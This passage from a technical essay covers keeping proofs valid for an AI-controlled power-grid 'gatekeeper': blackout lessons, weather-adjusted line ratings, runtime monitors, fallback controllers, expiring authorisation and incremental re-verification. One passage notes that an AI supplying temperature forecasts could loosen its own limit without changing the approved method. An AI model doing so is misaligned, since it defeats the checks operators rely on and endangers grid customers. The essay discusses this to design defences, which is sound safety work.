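Such a requirement can be hard to meet because it may conflict with another. Operators had reconnected lines between 12:00 and 12:30 to damp the oscillations, which Red Eléctrica considered the top priority. Rouco puts the damping during the oscillations at 1 per cent, while a Spanish procedure requires 5 per cent. Leaving the lines disconnected might have kept a larger voltage margin but allowed the oscillations to grow. If no available action can satisfy both requirements, a gatekeeper that refuses to act leaves the grid in danger. The specification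 therefore needs to state which requirement takes priority, and for how long.

### Signs that the limits were no longer enough

One warning came on 22 April, when, according to EPRI, voltages in south-western Spain rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV at some points. Some grid users' protection disconnected them from the transmission network. Two days later voltages fell just as quickly. On the morning of 28 April, protection disconnected two railway transformers while the transmission voltage was still within its range. Red Eléctrica later described this as a possible prelude to what happened at other substations.

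Rouco proposes measuring how fast the voltage changes as well as how high it is. His measure shows the disturbances of 22, 24 and 28 April clearly, and they disappear afterwards. EPRI agrees that limits on voltage alone are not enough for a grid with many inverter-based resources and rapid changes in output. I find the argument convincing, although a measure chosen after a blackout will naturally fit the days before it. Before adding the measure to a specification, an operator should check how often it would have raised an alarm on ordinary days.

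The official scale for classifying incidents did not count the overvoltage in Spain as a violation. The voltage was above 1.1 per unit (440 kV) for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), but the scale counts a voltage violation only after more than 30 seconds. The oscillations before the blackout didn't count as violations either. Someone who used this scale to decide when to revise a specification would have found no voltage problem in Spain until the blackout itself.

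The panel recommended that Spain apply the European range of 380 to 420 kV and that generators control voltage dynamically wherever possible. The second change may be fairly easy for many renewable plants, because Spain had required them to have the capability for many years without using it (EPRI, 2025). The panel also wanted automatic reactors, a live display of reactive reserves and checks on protection settings.

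Another recommendation, especially useful for maintaining a specification, is that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, including those that cause no wider problem. If a plant disconnects at 425 kV, the assumption that plants stay connected up to 435 kV is false, even if nobody lost power.

The panel recommended that operators share dynamic models and save a common snapshot of the European grid immediately after a major event. It also asked for permanent data-sharing rules. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Without such data, engineers can't tell whether a plant disconnected because the limit was wrong or because its owner had ignored the rules.

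### Recomputing a limit by a fixed procedure

Some limits, such as the temperature-adjusted line ratings in Texas, have to change every hour. According to FERC's *Docket No. RM20-16*, line ratings have typically been based on conservative assumptions about long-term, worst-case temperatures and other weather conditions.

FERC's Order No. 881, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2021), required transmission providers to adjust line ratings for air temperature. Providers must calculate hourly ratings for the next 240 hours, according to *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request* (Fernandez, 2025). For later dates, up to a year ahead, they use seasonal ratings, with at least four a year.

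A simplified calculation shows how much temperature matters. Current *I* heats a wire of resistance *R* at a rate of *I*²*R*, and the wire loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the air's. Ignoring sunlight and changes in wind, the maximum current is proportional to

√(*T*max − *T*air)

where *T*max is the highest temperature the wire may reach. Suppose *T*max is 75 °C and a line has a rating of 1,000 MW at an air temperature of 40 °C. At 20 °C it can carry about 1,250 MW, and at 45 °C only about 930 MW. A fixed rating that assumes 40 °C wastes capacity on cool days and is unsafe on exceptionally hot ones.

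When a power line's rating changes, the harm to be prevented and the method for calculating the rating stay the same. FERC (2023) defines a rating as a capability that the provider computes with a written methodology, so an outsider can repeat the calculation. A gatekeeper's specification could then take each line's current rating as an input and require the line's flow to stay below it, so the specification wouldn't need rewriting every hour.

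Input errors still affect the rating. If the forecast is 20 °C and the air reaches 25 °C, the rating in this example is about 5 per cent too high. An AI that supplied the forecast could therefore loosen its own limit without changing the approved method. To prevent this, the gatekeeper should take its temperatures from an independent source and reject any value outside a plausible range.

Implementing the order has taken years. MISO, which had a compliance date of July 2025, asked to postpone it until as late as December 2028. FERC's *Docket Nos. ER22-2363-002, ER22-2363-000* cites an estimate from MISO's market monitor that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024. *Smart budgeting can keep utilities ahead of FERC 881 compliance curve*, from the engineering company Burns & McDonnell, lists later deadlines ranging from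 April 2026 in New York to December 2028 for MISO and PJM. A gatekeeper working across several regions would need a record of which kind of rating each one supplies.

### Reviewing the assumptions at set intervals

A formula can adjust a rating to the weather, but a person has to study the current grid to find out whether an emergency scheme has become inadequate. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) covers remedial action schemes, which detect a particular problem on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. It requires a planning coordinator to evaluate each scheme at least once every five full calendar years. According to a 2015 draft, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), the evaluations are needed because changes in the network or in operating conditions may alter how well a scheme works or how it affects the grid.

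Suppose two lines carry 1,000 MW out of a region and each can carry 700 MW. If one fails, a scheme disconnects a 300 MW generator, and the remaining line carries exactly 700 MW. Over a few years, households in the region install solar panels that add 150 MW to the exports. The scheme still works as designed, but now leaves 850 MW on the remaining line. A large solar farm would probably prompt a study before it connected, but thousands of small installations might not.

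If such a problem is equally likely to arise at any time in a five-year review cycle, it will go unnoticed for two and a half years on average, even if every review finds it. Reviewing a scheme after a specified amount of change, such as 50 MW of new solar power, would catch this case sooner. Regular five-year reviews would still be useful for catching changes that nobody thought to track.

FERC explains that a reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the security of a wide area, must complete a review before a new or functionally modified scheme enters service. This rule works only if the owner recognises that it has modified the scheme, and in the solar example the owner has changed nothing.

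### When the hazard itself changes

Drainage engineers have a related problem with rainfall. They often design a system for a storm with a given annual probability, such as 1 per cent, and rely on published statistics for how much rain that means. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes these statistics. For Atlas 14, NOAA estimated the probabilities from past records and assumed that they don't change over time. It designed the successor, Atlas 15, to account for rainfall trends and climate projections.

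Suppose the old statistics give 100 mm in a day as the 1 per cent storm, and new statistics give that amount an annual probability of 2 per cent. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such storm rises from about 39 per cent to 64 per cent:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39 and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The old design storm no longer represents the risk that the city agreed to accept, even if the drains are in perfect condition and the model of how water flows through them is accurate.

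This changes how much space a gatekeeper that controls a storage basin must keep empty. If 60 per cent of the rain on one square kilometre runs into the basin, and the 1 per cent storm rises from 100 mm to 120 mm, the water entering the basin rises from 60,000 to 72,000 cubic metres. Ignoring any outflow during the storm, the gatekeeper must keep another 12,000 cubic metres free to provide the same protection.

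The city might not have that space. It could enlarge the basin, restrict building nearby, or accept more frequent flooding. Keeping the old 100 mm requirement would mean accepting more frequent flooding, even if nobody voted for it.

### Who may change an acceptable risk

Legislatures usually leave much of the work of setting acceptable risk to regulators such as FERC, rather than using the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues favour. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved PRC-012-2 in September 2017. In Spain, the operating rules, European regulation and CNMC's interpretation all affected the voltage limit. The ENTSO-E panel can recommend a stricter limit, but Power Magazine notes that its recommendations are voluntary. ENTSO-E says the regulatory frameworks need to adapt.

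These bodies rarely state how many blackouts are acceptable. The N-1 rule, for instance, contains no probability. One reason is that large blackouts are too rare to measure well. Rouco describes the 2025 blackout as the first in the history of the mainland Spanish system, and the earliest serious incident he lists dates from 1977. If blackouts occur at random at a constant rate, one blackout in the 48 years from 1977 to 2025 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about one every 9 years to about one every 1,900 years.

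An operator could loosen a limit, make blackouts ten times as likely, and see no difference in the record for decades. The people affected by the blackouts would have had no part in the choice and couldn't detect it afterwards. This is a strong reason to require a public decision before anyone loosens a limit.

Recomputing a limit needs no new decision if the procedure keeps the risk at the level the public body has already accepted. In the power-line example, the rating rises by about 25 per cent when the air cools from 40 to 20 °C, but the permitted wire temperature stays at 75 °C. Raising that temperature to 80 °C does need approval because the wire could then run hotter than before, even though this adds only about 4 per cent to the rating at 20 °C.

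Some cases are less clear. A new temperature sensor may be just a better input, while a new assumption about wind speed could change the risk on every line. The approved procedure should therefore list which inputs staff may update and within what range. Any other change would go through the regulator's approval process.

Tightening a limit usually needs less delay. Staff who find that plants disconnect at 425 kV shouldn't have to wait for a hearing before lowering a 435 kV limit. The operator can also improve safety without changing the legal limit, as Spain did by running five gas-fired units in Andalusia two days after the blackout. But customers pay for the extra generation, and a lower limit on a power line might force an operator to cut off a town. A temporary restriction should have an expiry date, so that a regulator has to decide whether its protection justifies the expense and the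 risk of outages.

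## Detecting in operation that the model no longer fits

Even a carefully maintained model can become wrong between reviews. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether observations still agree with the world model's assumptions. Before the gatekeeper releases an action, it saves the model's predicted outcome, which the monitor later compares with the meter readings. If the difference exceeds the error that the proof allowed for, the guarantee no longer covers the real system, even if every quantity is still within its limits.

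Suppose the voltage limit at some point on a grid is 1.05 pu, and the model predicts that an action will raise the voltage there to 1.035. The proof covers prediction errors of up to 0.010. The meter can be wrong by 0.002, so any difference above 0.008 might mean that the true error is too large. The response depends on the reading:

- At 1.038 the difference is 0.003, and the gatekeeper continues as before.
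- At 1.042 the difference is 0.007, which is close to the threshold. The gatekeeper restricts the AI to actions that would be safe even if the model's errors were twice as large.
- At 1.045 the difference is 0.010. The gatekeeper hands over to a fallback controller, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one can no longer be relied on.

The voltage is still acceptable in the last case, so there is time to respond. A state estimator's bad-data test might not detect the problem, because it compares readings taken at the same moment with each other. If new firmware has changed how a solar plant responds, the readings after an action can be fully consistent with each other but still differ from the prediction.

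### Deriving the check from the proof

An engineer who designs a monitor by hand might watch the wrong quantity or set too loose a threshold. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that instead derives the check from the verified model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extended the method to noisy sensors and imprecise equipment.

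A monitor has to detect danger before the system reaches its safety limit. A program can stop when it is about to break a rule, but a physical process can't be reversed. If a self-driving car must stay at least a foot from other cars, a collision may already be unavoidable when the gap shrinks to a foot. The monitor derived from the model therefore checks whether the car has enough distance to stop at its present speed.

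A grid battery shows how the method works. The battery can hold 10 megawatt-hours (MWh), and *E* is the energy in it now. Every quarter of an hour the controller chooses a charging power *u* in megawatts, and the model assumes that the charger delivers within 0.4 MW of it. An engineer first proves that the battery never overfills in the model if each choice satisfies

*E* + (*u* + 0.4) / 4 ≤ 10

The next step is to ask whether the model could have produced what the meters show. If the energy is *E*⁺ after a time *t* of up to a quarter of an hour, is there any run of the model that leads from *E* to *E*⁺? A theorem prover turns this into a condition that contains only measured quantities and the chosen power:

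(*u* − 0.4) *t* ≤ *E*⁺ − *E* ≤ (*u* + 0.4) *t*

The monitor evaluates both conditions during operation. The prover derives them by logical steps, so the monitor comes with its own proof. If both conditions hold, the model allows the observed step, and the safety proof applies to it.

Suppose the battery holds 8 MWh and an AI proposes to charge at 9 MW. The first condition allows at most 7.6 MW, so the gatekeeper discards the command and uses the fallback, which is to stop charging. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always recover from a bad command this way, because the command hasn't yet had any physical effect.

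The AI then proposes 6 MW, which passes, but a faulty charger delivers 9 MW. A monitor that checked only at the end of the quarter-hour would find 10.25 MWh in a battery that should hold no more than 10. A monitor that checked every minute would find 8.15 MWh after the first minute, when the model allows at most about 8.11, and the battery would still be 12 minutes from full.

For a model violation like this one, the theorem shows only the weaker result that the fallback would have kept the system safe in the model if it had taken over at the start of the faulty step. The monitor detects the fault only from its physical effects, so the operator also needs frequent measurements and some spare capacity.

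Noisy sensors delay detection further. If each energy reading can be wrong by 0.05 MWh, the monitor has to accept any change between readings that errors of that size could explain. The faulty charger could then go unnoticed for about four and a half minutes, which still leaves almost nine minutes before the battery is full. Widening the charger's error tolerance from 0.4 to 2 MW would reduce false alarms but also lower the AI's maximum permitted charging power from 7.6 to 6 MW.

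In the older Simplex architecture, a trusted controller takes over from an unverified one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors play the same role but also check compliance with the whole model. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) compiled verified monitors into programs and ran them on ordinary robotics hardware.

Mitsch and Platzer's main example is two aircraft avoiding each other. A national grid has thousands of interacting machines, and the work of turning a model into a simple condition can grow very quickly with the number of variables, so operators would probably have to apply the method to one battery or substation at a time.

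### Small errors and false alarms

A charger that always delivers 0.3 MW too much would pass every check in the battery example. The proof allows for that error, but a change from the charger's usual behaviour could be an early sign of a larger fault. A cumulative-sum test can detect small, persistent changes by adding up errors over time:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *zₜ* − *k*)

Here *zₜ* is the latest prediction error divided by its normal standard deviation, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*, and a second sum tracks errors in the other direction. With *k* = 0.5, four successive *zₜ* values of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.9 raise the sum from zero to 2.4, although none would be remarkable alone. If *h* = 5, a few more days like these would trigger an alarm.

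On a large grid, a test that rarely gives a false alarm for any one plant can still give false alarms every day. Suppose an operator tests its models of 1,000 plants once a day and investigates any error larger than three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, a correct model's error will exceed that threshold 0.27 per cent of the time, which gives about 2.7 false alarms a day. If one plant a week really changes, staff will get about 19 false alarms for each real change and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

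Raising the threshold solves that problem but creates another:

| Daily test | False alarms a day, 1,000 plants | Average days to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Average days to detect a shift of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single error above three standard deviations | 2.7 | 44 | 6 |
| Single error above four standard deviations | 0.06 | 741 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 4 |

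These figures assume that errors are independent and normally distributed. On a real grid, one storm could affect hundreds of plants at once, and large errors are often more common than the normal distribution predicts. The cumulative sum is clearly better for detecting small, lasting shifts, but an operator should also keep a separate limit on single errors, set at the largest error the proof allows. An error above that limit needs an immediate response, even if many recent alarms were false.

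### Experiments with a crane and a metal printer

In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) tested a monitor on a laboratory crane about half a metre high. A model plans how the crane moves a small container, and the monitor compares the recorded position, speed and swing with a simulation of the same move. The researchers set each alarm threshold at the largest error in ten normal runs.

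The researchers created a mismatch by raising the top speed in the crane's model by 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent above the normal 0.281 metres a second, and made ten runs at each setting. They had wanted to imitate worn bearings by tightening screws on the crane itself, but couldn't reliably return the screws to their original positions. The average relative error in position detected mismatches from 2 per cent upwards, the root-mean-square error in speed from 5 per cent, and the root-mean-square error in swing from 15 per cent. Another of the five measures often stayed below its threshold even for large mismatches.

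All five measures had looked suitable in an earlier simulation, in which the researchers gave the crane the wrong rope length. A monitor can therefore detect one fault in simulation and miss a different one on real equipment. The thresholds would also be too low for a grid. If normal runs are independent and alike, the eleventh run's error has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest error in the first ten. With one run a day at each of 1,000 plants, thresholds set this way would give about 91 false alarms a day.

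Mertens and Denil then had software estimate the crane's top speed from the 50 mismatched runs. The measured speed was 0.282 metres a second. The estimates averaged 0.294 when the software started from the model's incorrect speed, and 0.279 when it started from 90 per cent of that speed. The first average is about 4 per cent too high, although the paper gives 2.4 per cent. An automatic correction can therefore depend on the initial guess. This one would also have failed if the crane had changed in a way that the model's equations couldn't represent.

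*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. Its digital twin is a neural network that predicts how a system will respond to control. A monitor tracks how each new observation would change the network's parameters, and raises an alarm when the recent average is far from normal. The software then retrains a copy of the network on new data and tests it on further data. The copy replaces the live model only if its errors are lower at the 5 per cent significance level. After three failed attempts, the software can stop and request human help.

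The first test used a simple simulated system that changed abruptly at steps 200 and 1,500. The monitor raised alarms 7 and 13 steps after the changes, and new models took over after 156 and 163 steps. But the monitor then needed 700 more steps to learn what was normal for the new model. It was out of action for 849 of the 1,300 steps between the two changes, which would be about five weeks if each step were an hourly reading from a power plant.

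The version that Chen and colleagues recommend detected both changes in all 30 runs, but it raised false alarms in three of them. Another version, which retrained the whole network, missed the second change in nine runs.

The second test simulated a printer that builds metal parts with a laser. The researchers gradually changed the material, starting at step 2,000, until it contained 7.3 per cent of a different steel. The monitor raised an alarm after about 240 steps in one trial and 300 in another. In the second trial, the controller was supposed to keep the molten metal below a maximum depth at least 95 per cent of the time. The metal exceeded that depth in 46 per cent of steps without updates, 18 per cent with an update at every step, and 15.5 per cent with the full framework.

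Updating the model clearly helped, but the pool still exceeded the limit about three times as often as it should have. One reason is the delay before each update. Another is that a new model only has to predict better than the old one to be accepted, so it can still be too inaccurate to keep the system safe. A gatekeeper would need to compare the new model's error with the tolerance in the proof and redo the proofs the update affects.

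Automatic recalibration could also let a series of small changes take the system far from the one that engineers verified, if the monitor treats the system's behaviour after each update as normal. The tolerance in the proof should therefore stay fixed until someone verifies a new one.

Neither experiment shows that these methods would work on a grid. The crane repeats similar movements in a laboratory, and the printer existed only in a simulation. Each has a single operator and can stop when something goes wrong. Neither study tests equipment that belongs to hundreds of owners or a fault that happens once in ten years. Evidence from other fields is also limited. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 10 per cent of digital-twin studies demonstrated feedback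 from the twin to the physical system.

### Errors that appear only in a severe fault

Mertens and Denil point out that data from normal operation cover only normal conditions, so a monitor, like playback, misses errors that appear only in other conditions. If a solar plant's model wrongly predicts that the plant will stay connected during a deep voltage dip, the error will not show until such a dip occurs. The plant can then disconnect in a fraction of a second, before a monitor that receives readings every ten seconds can respond.

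If a dip deep enough to reveal the error occurs at a plant once in ten years on average, the error has about a 61 per cent chance of staying hidden for the next five years. Operators can find the error sooner by sharing evidence between plants. If 50 plants run the same control software with the same settings, they should have about five such dips a year between them. If the dips are independent, the chance of a year without one is less than 1 per cent. An unexpected disconnection at one plant should therefore raise an alarm about all 50.

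A small test can reveal some errors before they matter. In the town from the first section, an operator could check whether one of the three cables is disconnected by charging a battery in the town at 1 MW for a few minutes and measuring how much the town's voltage falls. If the voltage would fall by 0.10 per cent with three identical cables, it would fall by 0.15 per cent with two, because each would carry more of the current.

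If each voltage reading has a random error of 0.05 per cent, a single reading can't distinguish the two possibilities. Eighteen readings before the change and 18 after would separate them by three standard errors. With a reading every ten seconds, the test takes six minutes. Doubling the change to 2 MW would shorten the test to less than two minutes.

But the larger test would raise the town's demand from 9 to 11 MW. If only two cables were in service and one failed, the other would exceed its 10 MW limit. The gatekeeper has to check that a test is safe under every layout it is meant to distinguish. Discharging the battery at 2 MW would be better, because it provides the same information while reducing the load on the cables.

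Small tests can confirm a network's layout or show that a plant's voltage control is switched on, but they can't show how the plant will respond to a severe fault. So the proof still has to allow for a range of responses to such a fault.

### What happens after an alarm

An operator can stop a crane and look for the problem, but a grid has to keep supplying customers while engineers investigate. Freezing every setting is not safe for long, because demand will change. The fallback controller therefore has to keep operating the grid, and it must rely on weaker assumptions than the controller it replaces, because the handover would achieve little if both used the same incorrect network model. A suitable fallback might use voltage measurements at each substation, conservative fixed limits and human operators, without the AI's more economical switching plans.

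The fallback also has to cope with the conditions at the moment it takes over. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 97 MW to a town, and a battery supplies the town with another 8 MW. If the battery's behaviour no longer matches its model, the fallback can't count on it. Without the battery, the line would carry 105 MW, and a local gas plant that can raise its output by 1 MW a minute would need five minutes to remove the overload.

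The gatekeeper should have allowed the 97 MW only if the line could tolerate the brief overload. Otherwise, it needed to hold the flow at 92 MW from the start. More generally, let *F* be the set of states from which the fallback can satisfy the specification under a wider set of models than *M*. The gatekeeper should approve an action only if every state the action might lead to is in *F*. This leaves some capacity unused every day, but a fallback is of little use in an emergency if it works only when the system is well within its limits.

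An alarm doesn't identify its cause. Mertens and Denil note that their monitor could detect the effect of a gust of wind on an outdoor crane but not identify the wind as the cause. On a grid, an alarm could mean that the model is wrong, a meter has failed or, as at the Grand Coulee dam, a plant is faulty. Software therefore shouldn't refit the model automatically.

Control should not return to the AI just because the differences disappear, since the fallback may simply be avoiding the actions that exposed the error. Engineers should first find the cause, or limit the AI to actions that don't depend on the suspect part of the model.

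### Authorisation that expires

Some errors won't trigger an alarm until it's too late. The time-limited authorisation that Dalrymple and colleagues propose provides a second safeguard. The AI would lose its authority at expiry unless someone confirmed that the guarantee still applied, rather than keeping it until someone found a problem. For a grid, the safe mode after expiry would be the fallback controller.

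The benefit depends on how good the renewal check is. Suppose errors can arise at any time, authorisation lasts *T* days and each renewal has a probability *d* of revealing an existing error. An error then lasts on average

*T* (1/*d* − 1/2) days

With *T* = 30 and *d* = 0.9, that is about 18 days. With *d* = 0.3, it is 85 days. Halving *T* would reduce the 85 days to 42.5, but raising *d* to 0.9 would reduce them further. Renewal should therefore include fresh measurements and an inspection of records that the monitor can't test, as well as another run of the proof.

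Late renewals cost money even if nothing is wrong with the model. If authorisation lasts 30 days and one renewal in ten is three days late, the grid spends about 3.7 days a year under the fallback. If authorisation lasts seven days, the same rate of delay raises that to almost 16 days. At an assumed extra cost of £100,000 a day for more expensive generation, the shorter period would cost about £1.2m more each year.

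Renewals are also most likely to be late when the grid is changing fastest. After a storm has damaged dozens of lines, engineers have little time to make many corrections to the model. If the authorisation expires that week, the operator loses the AI's help during an emergency. Extending the authorisation automatically would be worse, because the model is least reliable then.

It is better to begin renewal well before the deadline and stagger the districts' expiry dates, so that one delay doesn't affect the whole grid. The gatekeeper could also reduce the AI's authority in steps. For example, it could double the safety margins in the last week and stop approving switching actions on the final day, leaving the AI in charge of a few batteries.

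Missing a renewal deadline must have consequences under any arrangement. MISO asked for more than three extra years to introduce temperature-adjusted line ratings, and a gatekeeper's operator would face similar pressure to postpone a difficult renewal. That pressure would be easier to resist if engineers could renew the guarantee quickly, without repeating every proof.

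## Re-verifying only what a change affects

Engineers have four ways to renew a guarantee after a change without repeating every proof. They can prove safety in advance for a whole range of models, or divide the system into components, each with guarantees that the others rely on. They can also show that the new model allows no behavior that the old one ruled out, or record the facts that each proof used. Each method works only under certain conditions, and a change to the infrastructure can break those conditions even if nobody edits the proof.

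### Proving safety for a range of models

Let *x* be the voltage deviation at a substation, scaled so that the limits are −1 and 1. At each step a controller applies a correction *u*, and changes in demand add a disturbance *w*. The next deviation is

*x′* = *a*·*x* + *u* + *w*

where *a* describes how strongly the present deviation carries over to the next step. Suppose the controller uses *u* = −0.9*x* and the disturbance never exceeds 0.4 in either direction. Then *x′* = (*a* − 0.9)*x* + *w*. If the voltage is within its limits now, the next deviation is at most |*a* − 0.9| + 0.4, which is no more than 1 as long as |*a* − 0.9| ≤ 0.6. The proof therefore covers every *a* from 0.3 to 1.5, even if *a* varies within that range from one step to the next.

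If new equipment raises *a* from 1.0 to 1.2, the bound on the next deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the old proof still applies. If *a* rises to 1.6, a deviation of 1 and a disturbance of 0.4 lead to a deviation of 1.1. This controller can't be proven safe because it isn't, so engineers have to change it and verify the new one. With *u* = −1.2*x*, for instance, the safe range of *a* becomes 0.6 to 1.8.

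Finding the safe region may take a long search, but rechecking it after an update takes one line of arithmetic. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to use this difference for larger systems by storing certificates, compact mathematical objects that take much less computation to check than to find. After a change, engineers could first test the old certificate on the new model and search for another only if the test fails.

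Covering more models leaves the AI with fewer permitted actions. Suppose the deviation is 0.8 and the AI may propose any correction. The gatekeeper approves a correction only if the next deviation stays within the limits for every *a* in the set and every possible disturbance:

| Values of *a* covered | Permitted corrections at *x* = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 only | −1.40 to −0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −1.24 to −0.36 |
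| 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.84 to −0.60 |

The widest set removes four fifths of the choices. At a deviation of 1, it permits only a correction of −0.9, and a set spanning more than 1.2 would permit no correction.

Two changes can also be safe separately but unsafe together. If *a* rises to 1.4, the next deviation is at most 0.9. If *a* stays at 1.0 but new customers raise the largest disturbance to 0.6, the next deviation is at most 0.7. With both changes, the deviation can reach 1.1. Two teams that each checked only their own change against the old model would therefore approve both changes.

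A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only models of this form. Suppose a new communications link delays each correction by one step, while *a* stays at 1.0. Starting from zero, three disturbances of 0.4 followed by two of −0.4 now produce deviations of 0.4, 0.8, 0.84, −0.28 and −1.44. The voltage breaks its limit even though *a* and *w* stay within their approved ranges. Before relying on the old proof, an operator therefore needs to check that an update changes only the numbers in the model.

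### Contracts between two grid areas

A large grid has too many variables to verify all at once, so engineers would want to verify it one component at a time. A contract specifies how a component must behave while stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. Engineers can freely replace a component as long as the new one satisfies the same contract.

Suppose a single line joins two grid areas, North and South. South's contract guarantees that its net exports to North, or net imports from it, never exceed 200 MW. The proof that North's own lines stay within their limits assumes that no line from another area carries more than 200 MW. The connecting line carries exactly South's net exports or imports, so South's guarantee makes this assumption true. South's operator can therefore replace a power plant without anyone rechecking North, provided South still meets its contract.

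The two operators then build a second line between the areas, which gives power a new route between the west and east of South. As a result, 250 MW that used to stay in South now crosses North. South also still exports 100 MW, so the old line carries 350 MW into North and the new one carries 250 MW back. The net exchange is 100 MW, so South has kept its promise. But a line inside North that used to carry 400 MW now carries 650 MW, above its limit of 600 MW.

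Nobody changed any equipment within South, and its proof is still correct. The error is in the step from South's promise to North's assumption, which was valid only with a single connecting line. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, make this step a separate part of the proof. Their work, which ARIA helped to fund, first requires two things of each component:

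*φ*(*s*) ∧ *α*(*i*) → *φ*(*s′*) and *φ*(*s*) → *γ*(*o*)

Here *φ* means that a state is safe, *α* is the assumption about the input *i*, and *γ* is the guarantee about the output *o*. If the current state *s* is safe and the input satisfies the assumption, the next state *s′* is also safe. Whenever the state is safe, the output satisfies the guarantee.

Engineers must then verify the connections by checking that the components' promises, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each component's assumption and whatever the whole system promises. A new line changes the connections, so engineers must repeat this check even if every component is unchanged.

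To repair the guarantee, South could promise to keep the flow on each connecting line below 200 MW, perhaps by installing equipment that steers power between the lines. South's engineers would have to prove that their area keeps the new promise. North's engineers would also have to redo their proof, because power can now enter their area at a second point. Proofs for the country's other areas could stay as they are if the flows at those areas' borders still met the existing contracts.

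North relies on South's guarantee, and South relies on North's. Capucci and Myers avoid circular reasoning because each output depends only on the component's present state. If both areas are safe now, their present outputs meet their guarantees, and those guarantees make the next states safe. On a real grid, however, the flow between two areas depends on both at the same instant, so engineers would have to choose the quantities at the border carefully.

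Writing suitable contracts is also difficult. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, consider networks in which every part may affect every other, and regard designing contracts as much harder than using existing ones. Loose contracts also waste capacity, since North must keep room for 200 MW from South all year even if South rarely sends more than 50 MW.

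### Showing that the new model allows nothing new

A new model refines an old one if everything it can do was already possible in the old model. Any specification that the old model met in every case then holds in the new one too:

new behaviours ⊆ old behaviours ⊆ safe behaviours

The grid battery in the previous section had a charger that delivered within 0.4 MW of the chosen power. If the operator replaces it with one that is accurate to 0.2 MW, the new model refines the old one, so the proof that the battery never overfills still applies. A charger that can deliver up to 0.5 MW too little, but never too much, fails the refinement check because the old model allowed a shortfall of at most 0.4 MW. This charger still can't overfill the battery, so a failed check means only that the old proof no longer applies and safety has to be shown another way.

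The new model may also be more detailed than the old one. In Capucci and Myers's rule for this case, engineers translate each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. If the translated state always matches the simpler model's state as both models run, a proof about the simpler model carries over to the detailed one. For example, engineers could represent a battery as 100 separate cells and translate each state by adding up the energy in the cells. The old proof would still show that the total never exceeds the battery's capacity, but not that every cell stays cool, because the old specification didn't cover individual cells.

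The same idea applies to updates of the gatekeeper's own software. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) describes a tool that compares two versions of a Python program. To pass, the new version must accept every input that the old one accepted and produce the same result or the same type of error. Without the condition on inputs, a new grid solver could pass by rejecting all the difficult cases and matching the old solver on the rest.

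In one test, Lwin's tool proved that two algorithms for writing numbers in base 36, as password-reset software does, always agree, although one builds the result from left to right and the other from right to left. Lwin tried an early version of the tool on updates from ten software projects and obtained four proofs, but the compared code had changed in only two of those four cases. Some of the other comparisons were inconclusive or used features the tool didn't support. Lwin also chose the programs for their usefulness and developed their proofs by hand or with an AI agent, so these results aren't a fair estimate of how often the method would succeed on a grid operator's software.

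### Recording which facts each proof used

If an update does allow new behaviour, engineers can still limit the work by rechecking only the proofs that depend on what changed. Suppose a proof for one district uses a transformer's rating, which comes from a table of cooling equipment. If someone corrects the table, the software traces the dependency from the table to the rating to the proof. A proof that uses neither the table nor the rating can stay as it is.

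Ammann describes a planned ARIA system that would build this into the database where engineers and AI agents store models, specifications and proofs. It would keep every version, including abandoned branches, and could reject a new claim unless a valid proof came with it. Checking would be incremental, so adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking the whole database. When two people's changes conflicted, the system would identify the requirement that the combination violates. In the voltage example, it should detect that *a* = 1.4 and a disturbance of 0.6 are unsafe together.

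In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a system of this kind can select what to recheck. Their tool works with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean already finds proofs that stop working. But a person has to judge whether a formal statement means what it should, and ProofPatch tracks whether that judgement is still valid after an edit, which Lean can't check.

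A statement's meaning can change even when its text doesn't. In the paper's main example, one function restricts a number to the range between a lower and an upper limit, and a second function uses it to produce scores from 0 to 100. Someone rewrites the first function so that it returns a different result when the lower limit is above the upper one. Although every proof still passes, ProofPatch requires a new review of a theorem that scores are never negative. That theorem mentions only the second function, but the second function calls the first. The theorem still means the same thing, because the lower limit of 0 is below the upper limit of 100, but the software can't establish that without a reviewer.

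To follow such chains, ProofPatch computes a fingerprint of each statement after Lean has expanded all its abbreviations. This fingerprint includes the fingerprints of all definitions the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, so it changes if any of them does.

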